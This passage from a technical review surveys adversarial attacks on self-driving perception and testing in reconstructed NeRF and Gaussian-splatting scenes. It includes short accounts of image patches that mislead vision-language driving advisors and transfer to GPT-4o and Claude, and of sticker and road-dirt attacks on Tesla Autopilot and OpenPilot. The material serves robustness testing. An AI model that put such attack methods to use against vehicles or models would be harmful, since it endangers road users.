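LeapVAD's row shows that correct perception doesn't guarantee safe advice. The system mentioned the pedestrian in 48% of the attacked frames but gave unsafe advice in 68%. These two groups must overlap in at least 16% of the frames, where it mentioned the pedestrian and still advised the car to accelerate.

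The errors also persisted, with the longest run of bad advice averaging 6 to 8 sampled frames, or at least three seconds at two frames per second. Fernandez and colleagues conclude that a vote over three to five frames wouldn't help, whereas Lu and colleagues had expected that it would. But the figures are slightly inconsistent. The billboard becomes visible at 80 metres, which a car at 85 km/h covers in 3.4 seconds, or about seven sampled frames, while LeapVAD's longest run on the motorway averaged 7.8 frames.

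Their ranking of the models also depends on which results are used. OmniDrive has the lowest overall rate of unsafe advice, at 73.5%, but Fernandez and colleagues call it the most vulnerable based on results by distance. They call LeapVAD the most robust, although it has the highest rate on the motorway. All three seem to fail badly, and the differences between them are unclear.

These percentages measure recommendations, not crashes. The study reports no control with a random patch or an ordinary advertisement, and it leaves physical tests to future work.

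Patches can also mislead general-purpose models not built for driving. In *PhysPatch*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2025) computed patches on freely available image encoders and tested them on commercial models, using single images from the nuScenes driving recordings. With a stop sign as the false target, the patches succeeded on 40.3% of images with GPT-4o and 14.5% with Claude Sonnet 4. Unlike the patches made for one segmentation network, these transferred to models whose weights the attacker didn't have. The results are only indirect evidence about cars, because the models answered questions about images and didn't control a vehicle.

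### Cars on sale

Outsiders can't inspect the trackers, maps and checks inside a car on sale, so researchers have to attack the car and watch what it does. In *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), Tencent Keen Security Lab put small stickers on the road in front of a Tesla Model S running software from 2018. The software detected them as a lane line, and the car steered towards the oncoming lane. Of the tests on commercial products, this is the closest to segmentation, because the software has to identify which parts of the image are lane markings.

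*Dirty Road Can Attack* (2021), by Sato, Shen and colleagues, disguised a patch as dirt on the road to mislead OpenPilot's lane-keeping. In 80 scenarios built from recorded drives, the patch pushed the car out of its lane more than 97% of the time. This took less than a second on average, which is less time than most drivers need to react. In simulation, the attack caused a crash every time. In the test on a real car, the researchers fed recorded effects of the attack into the software instead of driving over a printed patch. The results are good evidence that a lane error can cause a crash, but weaker evidence that a patch on a public road would cause the lane error.

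The most recent evidence from cars on sale concerns traffic sign recognition, which is further from the subject of this report. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025), Wang and several of the same colleagues tested published attacks on these cars. Some attacks worked every time against a particular function of a particular system, but most succeeded much less often than originally reported. One likely reason is that many of these systems keep a sign in memory from when they detect it until the car has passed it.

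Such a memory is much harder to defeat than a tracker that drops an object after six missed detections. If a patch has a 95% chance of hiding a sign in each frame, independently of the other frames, and the car records 60 frames on its approach, the chance that the car never detects the sign is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. The same memory helps an attacker who wants to add a false sign, since one brief success may be enough. Nobody seems to have tested whether cars on sale similarly remember lane edges or free space, which a segmentation attack would target.

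### Looking for attacks in crash records

None of these studies covers crash reports, recalls or defect complaints, so they can't show whether anyone has attacked a car in ordinary traffic. Such records would also be difficult to interpret. If a car ran a stop sign that had a sticker on it, the sticker may not be the cause, because many signs have stickers and perception software also fails without them. To show that the sticker caused the failure, an investigator would need to rerun the exact software version on the original camera frames with the sticker edited out.

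Even then, the rerun would show only that the sticker caused the error, not that someone had designed it to. The lack of a confirmed attack in a record is therefore weak evidence that no attack happened, especially if the car kept no images from the seconds before the crash.

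## Searching for driving failures inside reconstructed scenes

Developers can use the attackers' methods to look for driving failures before a crash happens, rather than rely on crash records, which rarely explain why a car failed. Gradient attacks trace an error to the pixels or lidar points that affect it most. In a reconstructed scene, a tester can also trace the error to objects in the street, because the renderers used for NeRF and 3D Gaussian splatting are differentiable. Software can therefore calculate how each pixel would change if an object's colour, shape or position changed. A tester can start from a driving error, such as a car drifting out of its lane, and calculate which change to an object would make it worse.

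Hand-built simulators such as CARLA don't provide these gradients. Testers can instead try scenes one by one, or paste simple shapes over the simulator's images and optimise the shapes.

### From a driving error back to an object's colour

Abeysirigoonawardena, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Transferable Adversarial Simulation Scenarios for Self-Driving via Neural Rendering*, avoid this limit by building a differentiable copy of the place where the car will drive. They call the copy a surrogate scene. Their method has six steps:

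1. Photograph the place from many known camera positions.
2. Fit a NeRF to the photographs.
3. Fit separate NeRFs to a few objects, such as a small car and a fire hydrant, and insert them into the scene.
4. Let the driving policy, a network that turns camera images into steering, follow a set route through the scene.
5. Calculate how the objects' colours should change to push the car further off its route, change them, and repeat from step 4 for 50 rounds.
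6. Put the recoloured objects into the original place and let the policy drive there.

Step 5 is the difficult one, because a colour affects every image in which the object appears, and each steering error changes where the car is when it takes the next image. Write $x_t$ for the car's position and heading at step $t$, $o_t$ for the camera image, $u_t$ for the steering and $\theta$ for the objects' colours. One step of the drive is

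$$o_t=h(x_t,\theta),\qquad u_t=\pi(o_t),\qquad x_{t+1}=f(x_t,u_t)$$

where $h$ is the renderer, $\pi$ the policy and $f$ a simple model of how the car moves. The search maximises $J(\theta)=\sum_t e(x_t)$, where $e$ is the cross-track error, the car's distance from the middle of the road.

Ordinary backpropagation would have to store all the intermediate results of rendering every image until the drive ends, and it ran out of memory on longer drives. Abeysirigoonawardena and colleagues use implicit differentiation instead, also known as the adjoint method. It simulates the drive once and then works backwards from the last step, computing

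$$\lambda_t=\frac{\partial e}{\partial x_t}+\left(\frac{\partial x_{t+1}}{\partial x_t}\right)^{\!\top}\lambda_{t+1},\qquad \nabla_\theta J=\sum_t\left(\frac{\partial x_{t+1}}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top}\lambda_{t+1}$$

Here $\lambda_t$ measures how much the total error from step $t$ onwards would grow if something nudged the car at that moment. It has only three numbers, two for position and one for heading, so the memory needed for the gradient doesn't grow with the length of the drive.

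Suppose the car moves one metre per step along a straight road, and a misleading image turns it by 0.01 radians. After one step it is 1 cm off course, after two steps 2 cm, and so on. These errors add up to 55 cm if ten steps are left, but only 3 cm if two are left. The search therefore gives more weight to images early in the drive.

When the car drifts, its camera sees the street from a new angle, but the method ignores this effect when computing the gradient. Abeysirigoonawardena and colleagues found that including it made the error fluctuate too much for gradients to be useful. The simulated drive in step 4 still includes it, so the omission affects how the search chooses its next change but not how it scores the result.

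### How well the failures carried over

In the first test, Abeysirigoonawardena and colleagues used the CARLA simulator in place of a real location. They fitted a surrogate to 1,800 images of a three-way junction and inserted two small cars and three hydrants. A single hydrant has about five million adjustable colour values. For comparison, they tried 50 sets of random colours and kept the worst.

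The second test used a RACECAR/J, a small radio-controlled car that drove around a square track in an indoor room. The surrogate came from 2,161 phone images, and the inserted object was a square with an optimised pattern at one corner of the track. In one version, software overlaid the pattern on the car's camera feed. In the other, a 27-inch monitor beside the track displayed it. The total cross-track error, averaged over five searches, was:

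| Drive | No attack | Surrogate, random colours | Surrogate, optimised | Original place, random colours | Original place, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, straight on | 1,166 | 1,132 | 2,347 | 1,193 | 1,702 |
| CARLA, right turn | 1,315 | 2,084 | 4,105 | 1,476 | 2,101 |
| CARLA, left turn | 1,448 | 1,460 | 4,125 | 1,158 | 2,240 |
| Model car, overlaid pattern | 48 | 34 | 157 | 46 | 248 |
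| Model car, pattern on monitor | 48 | 34 | 157 | 47 | 76 |

In CARLA, the optimised colours raised the error by 46% to 60%, about a quarter to a half of the increase in the surrogate. The surrogate therefore overestimated the effect but was right that the error would increase. On the right turn, even random colours appeared harmful in the surrogate but had little effect in CARLA.

The physical result is much weaker than the overlay result suggests. With the pattern on the monitor, the error averaged 76 with a standard deviation of 48, so one or two bad runs may account for most of the increase. Abeysirigoonawardena and colleagues report that the car left the track "on occasion" but don't say how many times. They also write that the attacks often transfer, without giving a success rate.

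The driving policy was also easier to study than a commercial system because it was the researchers' own network, it only steered, and the car drove at a constant speed. They had trained it partly on images from the surrogate so that it wouldn't fail there just because the rendering looked slightly different. A carmaker's finished product wouldn't have had this training and might fail in the surrogate for reasons that don't exist on the road. The method also needs gradients through the policy, which an outside tester usually can't get.

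### Why a search needs a control object

An inserted object hides part of the street, so these searches need an ordinary object for comparison, just as patch tests need a random patch. Two 2023 papers, both called *Adv3D*, search for harmful vehicles, and the first shows how much harm an ordinary object can do. In it, Li, Lian and Chen (2023) optimised the paintwork of a NeRF car, keeping its shape fixed, so that detectors miss the other vehicles around it. They used expectation over transformation, as for printed patches, placing the car at random positions and angles in nuScenes images and lowering the detector's confidence in every object it found. They then pasted the finished car into images that the search hadn't used.

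The nuScenes detection score combines how many objects a detector finds with how accurately it describes them. For BEVDet, a camera-based detector, the score was 0.382 on the original images and 0.224 with adversarial cars inserted. With ordinary cars inserted in the same way, it was 0.302, so about half of the drop came from the insertion itself.

Part of that half comes from the scoring rather than from perception errors. Li, Lian and Chen acknowledge that they left the inserted cars out of the ground-truth labels, so a detector that correctly found one was penalized for a false positive. They also write that the attack works from every position and angle they tried, because average precision always fell by more than 30%. But inserting ordinary cars had already lowered it by 24%, so much less of the drop can be attributed to the paintwork in the weaker positions.

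The texture transferred almost completely between detectors, unlike the patches made for segmentation networks. BEVDet's average precision fell from 0.307 to 0.234 with the ordinary cars used as a control, to between 0.140 and 0.148 with cars optimised against four other detectors, and to 0.132 with cars optimised against BEVDet itself.

Li, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, criticise Adv3D's test because it puts two cars at random into each camera view, where they block much of the scene before any attack begins. The pasted cars also ignore what should stand in front of them. SABER instead places a two-metre-high cylinder 10 cm from the rear corner of a vehicle, renders it consistently for all six cameras, and cuts away the parts that nearer objects would hide. Its control is a plain grey cylinder in the same place. The detection scores were:

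| Test and detector | Nothing inserted | Ordinary object | Adversarial object | Share of the fall due to the ordinary object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adv3D, BEVDet | 0.382 | 0.302 | 0.224 | 51% |
| SABER, BEVDet | 0.394 | 0.368 | 0.267 | 20% |
| SABER, BEVDet4D | 0.447 | 0.427 | 0.336 | 18% |
| SABER, BEVFormer | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.340 | 9% |

This experiment is cleaner, and most of the fall in score now comes from the optimised object. Correct occlusion also reduces the measured effect. Without it, the adversarial cylinder lowered BEVDet's score to 0.210 instead of 0.267.

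Li, Xiang and colleagues also claim that their attack is far stronger than Adv3D, citing a 41.4% fall in the detection score. That figure matches their BEVDet result without the occlusion step, relative to the grey cylinder. With the occlusion step, the fall is 28%. Adv3D's own figures show a 26% fall relative to ordinary cars. The two tests differ too much to rank the attacks, but the advantage looks small.

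The control is also imperfect, because the search changed both the cylinder's shape and its colours, while the control was smooth and grey. A brightly coloured cylinder with a random pattern would have been a fairer comparison. The number of objects also matters, since ten grey cylinders scattered through a scene lowered BEVDet's score from 0.394 to 0.320 without any attack. In a physical trial, a printed adversarial cylinder shifted the detected position of a parked car or added a false detection, while a grey cylinder did neither, but the only evidence given for this is example pictures.

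### Searching vehicle shapes while the car drives

Both of these tests score a detector on recorded images. The second paper with the name, *ADV3D* (Sarva, Wang and colleagues, 2023), from the self-driving company Waabi, lets the whole driving system react. Its scenes are lidar reconstructions of 100 highway recordings, each 20 seconds long, with surfaces made of small patches rather than a NeRF or Gaussians.

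The search changes the shape of the nearest vehicle ahead. To keep the shapes plausible, Sarva and colleagues reduced the differences among many 3D vehicle models to a few numbers, which control properties such as width and height. The search keeps each number within the range found in those models. It uses Bayesian optimisation, which estimates from earlier trials which shape is most likely to do harm and tests that one next. This needs no gradients, so it works on any driving software the tester can run. One hundred trials per recording were enough.

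They compared two ways of searching. In the open-loop search, the car followed its recorded path whatever its software decided. In the closed-loop search, the software drove. They then tested the shapes from both searches in closed loop on two driving systems. System A detects vehicles as boxes, and system B estimates which space is occupied:

| System and vehicle shape | Perception score | Sideways acceleration, m/s² | Jerk, m/s³ |
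|---|---|---|---|
| A, original | 88.2 | 0.194 | 0.331 |
| A, from open-loop search | 88.3 | 0.207 | 0.337 |
| A, from closed-loop search | 80.1 | 0.265 | 0.401 |
| B, original | 83.1 | 0.263 | 0.315 |
| B, from open-loop search | 85.7 | 0.279 | 0.424 |
| B, from closed-loop search | 78.8 | 0.308 | 0.431 |

Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, which passengers feel as roughness. For system A, shapes from the open-loop search had almost no effect once the car could react. For system B, they caused nearly as much jerk as shapes from the closed-loop search. The evidence for closed-loop search is therefore good, but less consistent across the two systems than the paper suggests.

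The title describes the objects as "safety-critical", but none of these results is a collision. A sideways acceleration of 0.265 m/s² is under 3% of gravity, which most passengers wouldn't notice. A few hard stops may not show up in an average, though, and the paper shows one case in which a tiny city car made the system brake strongly.

The choice of what to maximise matters a great deal, because a fall in detection precision, like a fall in mIoU, is a fairly poor guide to how the car will drive. In ten of the recordings, a search that attacked only detection cut average precision from about 89% to 70%, but the planned sideways acceleration fell slightly, from 0.261 to 0.239 m/s². A search that combined detection, prediction and planning cut precision only to 75% but raised the acceleration to 0.411 m/s².

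For one recording, Sarva and colleagues also tried all 746 vehicle shapes in their library. They present this as a rival search method, but it is effectively a control. The worst library shape lowered average precision from 98.7% to 52.7%, and the optimised shape lowered it to 50.3%. In that scene, an ordinary vehicle model impaired the detector almost as much as one designed to do so. Optimisation took 20 hours of graphics-processor time, compared with 147 for trying every shape, and only the optimised shape made the drive rougher.

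### Fixed scenarios for named planners

A tester can also write the dangerous situations by hand and give every planner the same ones. *NeuroNCAP* (Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues, 2024) does this in NeRF scenes fitted to 14 nuScenes recordings, using situations taken from Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars. In each one, the car will hit another vehicle after about four seconds unless it brakes or steers. The other vehicle is stationary in the lane, approaching head-on, or crossing from the side.

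The simulator renders the camera images, the planner chooses a path, and a controller converts the path into steering and acceleration. A vehicle model then moves the car, and the simulator renders the next images. Each scenario runs 100 times with small random changes to the other vehicle's position, angle and speed.

They tested UniAD and VAD, two research networks that plan a path directly from camera images. UniAD normally has a post-processing step, which adjusts the planned path to avoid space that the network expects to be occupied. Ljungbergh and colleagues ran both planners with and without such a step. They also wrote a very simple baseline, which uses the same networks' detections, drives straight on, and brakes if it will reach an object ahead in under two seconds. The share of runs that ended in a collision was:

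| Planner | Stationary | Head-on | From the side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple braking rule, UniAD's detections | 9.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Simple braking rule, VAD's detections | 6.0% | 100% | 100% |
| UniAD, no post-processing | 87.8% | 98.4% | 79.6% |
| UniAD, with post-processing | 34.8% | 92.4% | 78.8% |
| VAD, no post-processing | 96.2% | 99.6% | 81.6% |
| VAD, with post-processing | 28.7% | 73.6% | 49.8% |

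The braking rule is a useful control because it separates detection failures from planning failures. It shows that the networks usually detected the stopped vehicle but drove into it anyway. The rule can't prevent a head-on collision, since braking doesn't stop the other car, but it reduces the speed of impact.

The NeuroNCAP score gives credit for that. A run without a collision earns 5 points, and a run with one earns

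$$4\cdot\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{v_i}{v_r}\right)$$

where $v_i$ is the impact speed and $v_r$ is the impact speed if the car does nothing. In head-on runs with UniAD's detections, the braking rule scored 1.80, so it removed roughly 45% of the impact speed on average. UniAD without post-processing scored 0.10. The few runs without a collision account for 0.08 of that, so in the rest it hardly slowed down.

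Post-processing moves each point of the planned path separately. In some runs it pushed the points to the wrong side, so the car steered into the other vehicle and sped up just before impact.

*DecoupleGS* (Li, Ni and colleagues, August 2026) does something similar with Gaussian splatting. It stores the street and the vehicles as separate sets of Gaussians, so a tester can place any of 20 vehicles in any of 25 recorded scenes, adjust their lighting, and let them react to the tested car. The simulator runs at about 35 to 45 frames per second on one graphics card, which makes long interactive tests practical.

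They tested UniAD and VAD over 50 episodes at each of four preset difficulty levels:

| Level | UniAD, driving score | VAD, driving score | UniAD, success rate | VAD, success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.725 | 0.680 | 85% | 82% |
| Medium | 0.540 | 0.450 | 71% | 63% |
| Hard | 0.380 | 0.250 | 52% | 41% |
| Extreme | 0.195 | 0.120 | 31% | 22% |

Each level makes traffic denser, the light worse and other drivers more aggressive at the same time. The scores therefore show that both planners cope badly with harder streets, but not which change is responsible. A gradient search is better suited to finding the cause, because it changes particular objects and measures the effect.

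UniAD leads at every level, whereas VAD with post-processing had far fewer collisions in NeuroNCAP. The two studies may not disagree, because the published version of UniAD includes post-processing and the published version of VAD doesn't. When those versions are compared in NeuroNCAP, UniAD also does better, colliding in 69% of runs against VAD's 93%. Post-processing, a small piece of code that runs after the network, can therefore affect collision rates more than the choice of network.

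### A failure found is not a failure rate

Like a successful attack on pixels, a successful search proves that a failure exists. Whether the failure would also happen on the road depends on how faithful the reconstruction is. The most direct check is to repeat the situation in the original place, as Abeysirigoonawardena and colleagues did.

The search doesn't tell anyone how often the failure will happen. For accidental failures, the overall rate is

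$$P(\text{failure})=\sum_k P(\text{situation }k)\;P(\text{failure in situation }k)$$

Fixed scenarios estimate how likely a collision is once a situation arises, but only for a few situations. UniAD with post-processing hit the stationary vehicle in 34.8% of runs. If a driver met such a blocked lane once every 10,000 hours (an invented figure), this situation alone would cause about one collision every 29,000 hours. If the situation were ten times as common, it would cause ten times as many collisions. NeuroNCAP doesn't measure how often the situation occurs, and its 34.8% also depends on how closely its random changes resemble real traffic.

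An adversarial search doesn't estimate either factor, because it looks for the worst case. The probability that a fire hydrant will have one particular pattern of five million adjustable colour values is unknown, but practically zero unless somebody paints it that way. If an attacker might do so, the developer needs to know that the failure exists, and its natural frequency hardly matters. Waabi's search is more relevant to accidents because it stays close to vehicles that people drive, but the share of its trials that end in failure still mostly reflects how well the search works.

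Measuring a failure rate directly takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving, according to a RAND estimate cited by Abeysirigoonawardena and colleagues. If failures occur independently at a rate $r$ per mile, the chance of none in $n$ miles is $e^{-rn}$. This falls to 5% when $rn$ is about 3, so $n$ miles without a failure show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about $3/n$. Showing that failures happen less than once in 100 million miles therefore takes about 300 million miles without one. At an average of 30 mph, 100 cars driving nonstop would need about 11 years, and a major software update could make the earlier miles irrelevant.

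A search that finds no failures can be misleading. In the straight-on CARLA test, 50 random sets of colours had no effect in the surrogate, while 50 rounds of gradient search doubled the error. A tester using only random search would have passed the policy.

A policy retrained on the failures that one search found can still fail under another. Abeysirigoonawardena and colleagues retrained their policy on 24,000 frames that included the adversarial objects. The same attacks then had almost no effect, with errors of 1,250, 1,307 and 1,419 on the three routes. They then trained a more robust policy with the objects in random positions as well, and searched over positions and colours together. Gradients work poorly for positions because moving an object slightly can change the error abruptly, so they started from several random positions and refined each one. In CARLA, the error rose from 1,648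 to 2,707 on the right turn and from 1,353 to 1,808 on the left turn, and the policy withstood the attack only on the straight route.

Li, Lian and Chen found the same with detectors. Training on one adversarial car raised the detection score under that attack from 0.224 to 0.264, but the score was 0.228 when the attack used a newly optimised car.

An unsuccessful search is weak evidence that the software is safe unless the tester states which objects and properties the search could change, how many trials it ran, and whether it can find a known failure. The tester can easily check the last point by running the search on an older version of the software with a known fault. The search is also limited to what the scene contains. If a supplier has edited a cyclist out of the photographs, the search will not find a collision with that cyclist, however many trials it runs.

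## How well reconstructed scenes stand in for the road

A search inside a reconstructed scene can produce a collision that would never happen on the road, because the renderer drew part of the street wrongly and the driving software reacted to the mistake. It can also miss a real failure if the rendered street is easier to interpret than the actual one.

### Where renderings go wrong

A reconstruction is most reliable near the path that the recording car drove, because the photographs show little of what was hidden from that path, such as the far side of a parked van. A closed-loop test leaves the path as soon as the planner does something the recorded driver didn't. *SymDrive* (2025) compares methods on views shifted three metres sideways, roughly one lane. No real photographs exist for such views, so the paper uses the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics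 of two sets of images after a neural network has encoded them. Street Gaussians, a common method for driving scenes, scores 131, and SymDrive scores 75, where lower is better. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) is more cautious. Its benchmark uses Gaussian-splatting views at most two metres to either side of the recorded driver's path and discards scenes that look poor.

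Moving objects cause a second kind of error. Many renderers treat each vehicle or person as a rigid object moving along a path, which works for a car but not for a walking pedestrian. *URL-Sim* shows that pedestrians and cyclists modeled as rigid leave ghost images or collapse in lidar scans.

Lighting is a problem whenever a tester moves or inserts an object, because the fitted colours include the light at the time of recording. *Real2Sim* keeps each Gaussian's colour constant while its simulation moves the object, so a car that rolls from sunlight into shade still looks sunlit. A detector might then miss the car because of a lighting error that wouldn't occur on a real road.

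Simulating lidar has its own difficulties. Some pulses never return, and glass may be transparent to the camera but not to the laser, or the reverse. During one turn of a lidar that scans ten times a second, a car at 50 km/h moves 1.4 metres. *Unified Sensor Simulation for Autonomous Driving* points out that the sensor can therefore record the same vehicle twice, at the start and end of a turn. A renderer that treats the scan as instantaneous does not reproduce this double recording.

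### The same frames, real and rendered

Lindström, Hess and colleagues (2024), in *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?*, measured how much such errors affect perception networks. They used 111 daytime nuScenes recordings without heavy rain, because no driving renderer of the time could handle lens flare or water spray. They fitted NeuRAD, then the leading NeRF method for driving, to each scene, holding out the test frames. They rendered the held-out frames from the original camera positions and ran four networks on both the real and rendered versions.

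Three of the networks detect objects and one, MapTRv2, draws a road map. The study measured both average precision, which scores the output against human labels, and detection agreement, which compares the detections on the real and rendered frames. Detection agreement scores each set of detections using the other as the correct answer, then averages the two scores. Identical sets score 100.

| Network | Precision, real | Precision, rendered | Fall | Agreement |
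|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D, objects | 32.2 | 13.5 | 58% | 46 |
| PETR, objects | 38.6 | 20.2 | 48% | 55 |
| BEVFormer, objects | 38.4 | 29.1 | 24% | 77 |
| MapTRv2, road map | 64.5 | 54.0 | 16% | 72 |
| MapTRv2, map of areas not used in training | 26.6 | 23.2 | 13% | 67 |

The gap depends heavily on the network, so a renderer that is good enough for testing BEVFormer may be useless for testing FCOS3D. Most of the loss comes from missed or false detections, while the objects the networks do find have roughly the right size and direction. The road map is less affected, probably because NeuRAD renders static surroundings better than traffic. The views tested here are the easiest to render, since they lie between photographs NeuRAD had used.

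*DriveE2E* (2025) found that detection performance drops between simulated and real data, but it reported similar drops between real datasets that different cars recorded with different sensors. Comparing real and reconstructed versions of the same frame avoids mistaking differences between cars and sensors for effects of the reconstruction.

### Teaching the network to ignore rendering errors

Lindström and colleagues then tried to make the networks less sensitive instead of improving the renderer. They trained each network further in one of three ways. The first added noise, blur and colour changes to the photographs. The second mixed in NeuRAD renderings of 110 training scenes. The third used a network that had learned from those renderings to add NeRF-like flaws to any photograph, which is much cheaper than fitting a NeRF to every scene. Average precision on real and rendered frames was:

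| Network | No additions | Noise and blur | Renderings | Imitated flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 32.2, 13.5 | 32.5, 13.5 | 31.2, 23.5 | 32.5, 24.5 |
| PETR | 38.6, 20.2 | 34.0, 20.4 | 35.1, 29.3 | 31.4, 26.1 |
| BEVFormer | 38.4, 29.1 | 38.9, 31.0 | 38.5, 31.7 | 37.5, 33.0 |
| MapTRv2 | 64.5, 54.0 | 65.1, 55.2 | 64.9, 56.0 | 62.5, 56.8 |

Retraining with imitated flaws works about as well as retraining with real renderings, and it reduces the drop for FCOS3D from 58% to 24%. PETR lost 7 of its 39 points on real photographs, although Lindström and colleagues conclude that the method reduces performance on real data little or not at all. Some of PETR's loss may come from the retraining itself, because the version without additions used a learning rate 2,000 times lower. A carmaker that uses this method also has to put the retrained network in the car, or it will have tested a different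 network from the one its cars use.

The networks did worse when Lindström and colleagues moved the virtual car sideways in 14 of the scenes. For the version of BEVFormer trained on imitated flaws, agreement fell from 77 to 68 with a one-metre shift and to 60 with a two-metre shift. MapTRv2's precision fell from 59 to 40 with a two-metre shift. In one example, the shifted car should have straddled the left edge of the road, but MapTRv2 drew the edge as if the car were still inside it.

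Another test suggests that this is partly due to MapTRv2 and not only to the renderer. When Lindström and colleagues turned the cameras by 90 degrees, MapTRv2's precision fell to 7, although the renderings didn't look noticeably worse. Adding rendered views at such angles to the training data raised it to 36. MapTRv2 had been trained on few views from that direction, so it might have failed on real photographs too. Lindström and colleagues say that they can't fully separate the two causes.

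### Why a good PSNR is not enough

NeuRAD's renderings of the held-back frames had a PSNR of 26.5 dB, or a typical error of 12 colour levels. An adversarial image with ε = 8/255 has a PSNR of at least 30 dB against the original. By this measure it is closer to the photograph than NeuRAD's renderings are, but it can still ruin a network's output. The effect of errors on the output depends on where they lie and whether the network is sensitive to them.

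PSNR also averages over the whole frame. Suppose a distant pedestrian covers 1,000 of a frame's 1.44 million pixels, and the renderer replaces them with road that differs by 100 colour levels. If the frame would otherwise score 26.5 dB, this error lowers it to 26.3 dB. A frame whose only error is that every pixel is 12 levels too bright also scores about 26.5 dB, though that error would hardly affect most detectors.

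Lindström and colleagues found that all the image scores they compared correlated to some degree with BEVFormer's detection agreement. The feature-based LPIPS distance and FID tracked agreement best, with the fewest outliers. FID is more useful for shifted views because it needs no matching photograph. Both scores are still indirect, and detection agreement is a better test where real frames exist.

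Even agreement can mislead if a network gives the same answer for different reasons. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, look for this by finding which parts of an image decide the output:

1. Take a real image and its synthetic counterpart.
2. For each, use gradients to search for a small change to the pixels that shifts the network's output by a set amount.
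3. Record where the changes fall, and average them over a coarse grid.
4. Compare the two grids. A large difference means that the network relied on different parts of the scene.

The calculation in step 2 resembles an adversarial attack, though its purpose is to explain the network. Another version adds up the changes by class, so a tester can see, for instance, that a steering network relied on lane markings in the photograph but on the sky in the synthetic image.

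Safaei and colleagues tested ten image generators on a steering network and two segmentation networks, one for drivable road and one for lane lines. Similarity in the images or in the networks' outputs was at best weakly related to similarity in the evidence the networks relied on. Noise in the method for measuring that evidence could also produce a weak relation, but the method did detect a planted difference that the outputs didn't reveal. The generators were diffusion models, so the size of this problem in NeRF or Gaussian splatting scenes is unknown.

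### A robot in the reconstructed street and in the real one

Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *DriveEnv-NeRF*, compared simulated driving with real driving in the same place. They filmed a route at different times of day and fitted a NeRF with adjustable lighting. They extracted a solid 3D model from the NeRF so that a game engine could detect collisions. A driving policy then learned by trial and error to follow a straight road or turn right, using only camera images.

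One version of the policy trained on ordinary game-engine graphics, one on NeRF images in fixed light, and one on NeRF images in varying light. Shen and colleagues then let a ClearPath Husky, a small wheeled robot, drive the real route. The success rates were:

| Task and training images | Training | Validation | Real route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, game engine | 94% | 57% | 0% |
| Straight, NeRF, fixed light | 100% | 19% | 0% |
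| Straight, NeRF, varying light | 99% | 98% | 80% |
| Right turn, game engine | 73% | 54% | 0% |
| Right turn, NeRF, fixed light | 100% | 95% | 67% |
| Right turn, NeRF, varying light | 100% | 100% | 83% |

The policies trained on game-engine graphics were also validated on them, so only the four NeRF rows show how well a NeRF predicts real driving. NeRF validation ranked all four correctly, which supports Shen and colleagues' claim that it can forecast relative performance. But it underestimated the failure rate every time, by 17 to 28 percentage points. For the right turn in fixed light, the policy failed in 5% of validation drives and 33% of the robot's real drives. Shen and colleagues report ten runs per experiment, but ten single drives can't give a rate of 67%, so the number of real drives is unclear.

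The renderings understated the performance of Lindström and colleagues' networks but overstated that of these policies, probably because the policies had trained on NeRF images of the same place. Part of the difference between rendered and real performance also has physical causes. Shen and colleagues mention a shaking camera and slipping wheels, which a better renderer wouldn't fix.

### Camera and lidar simulators in 2026

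Renderers have improved since these studies. *Unified Sensor Simulation for Autonomous Driving* presents XSIM, a Gaussian simulator that accounts for cameras and lidars capturing each frame gradually and gives each Gaussian separate opacities for camera and lidar. On unseen frames from Argoverse 2, a driving dataset, XSIM reaches a PSNR of 29.4 dB, compared with 26.5 dB for NeuRAD. LPIPS falls from 0.30 to 0.25, and the error in the lidar points roughly halves. On PandaSet, another driving dataset, the gain in PSNR is only 1 dB.

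The perception gap is probably smaller with XSIM, since LPIPS tracked that gap well in 2024. But the XSIM paper's main experiments score images and lidar points without running a perception network on them, and the paper shows only example pictures for views three metres to the side.

*URL-Sim* simulates only lidar, using a jointed body model for pedestrians and allowing cyclists to deform. On four Waymo recordings, its median depth error is 0.018 and its root-mean-square error is 5.98, presumably in metres. Most points are therefore accurate to about two centimetres, but a few are far off. For example, errors of 60 metres in just 1% of the points would produce a root-mean-square error of 6 metres. A planner could tolerate bad points scattered over distant trees, but not on a pedestrian. The test covers only 20 scans per dataset. The authors also warn that the method needs accurate tracking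 of every road user, may do worse in crowds, and may distort unseen areas when the viewpoint moves far from the original.

*Real2Sim* adds collisions to Gaussian scenes, but some vehicles look blurred or incomplete from sides the cameras didn't record. Each car is modeled as a single soft body, with its material set to "jelly". In one simulated crash at 3.5 m/s (about 13 km/h), with gravity switched off to keep the vehicles level, an SUV lifts the car in front into the air. The authors acknowledge that they haven't calibrated the physical properties, so for now these scenes are better suited to giving a detector examples of what a crash might look like than to predicting how one would unfold.

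*Cam2Sim* (2026) rebuilds a recorded drive in the CARLA simulator and then replaces CARLA's graphics with Gaussian splatting. This brings the images closer to the recording, both frame by frame and in their overall statistics.

### When the search finds the renderer's weak points

All these results describe ordinary scenes. An adversarial search is harder to trust, because it picks the worst case it can find and has no way of knowing whether the network or the renderer caused it. Write $J_{\text{road}}(\theta)$ for the harm that an object with properties $\theta$ would do on the road, and $e(\theta)$ for the error that the rendering adds. The search looks for

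$$\max_\theta\ \left[J_{\text{road}}(\theta)+e(\theta)\right]$$

and so it favours objects for which $e(\theta)$ is large. Suppose 1,000 paint patterns are all harmless on the road, and rendering errors shift their measured harm up or down at random, with a standard deviation of 1. The average is still about zero, but the most harmful pattern will score about 3.2. A tester who reports only that pattern will report a failure that doesn't exist.

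Gradients make the problem worse because they pass through the renderer and can lead the search directly to the renderer's flaws. The search might, for example, give an object a colour that changes with viewing direction as no paint could. This may partly explain why objects optimised in a surrogate scene kept only a quarter to a half of their effect in the original scene. A tester can prevent some of this by giving each point of the object one fixed colour and by staying close to the recorded path.

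### Telling the two kinds of failure apart

| Check | Question it answers | Status |
|---|---|---|
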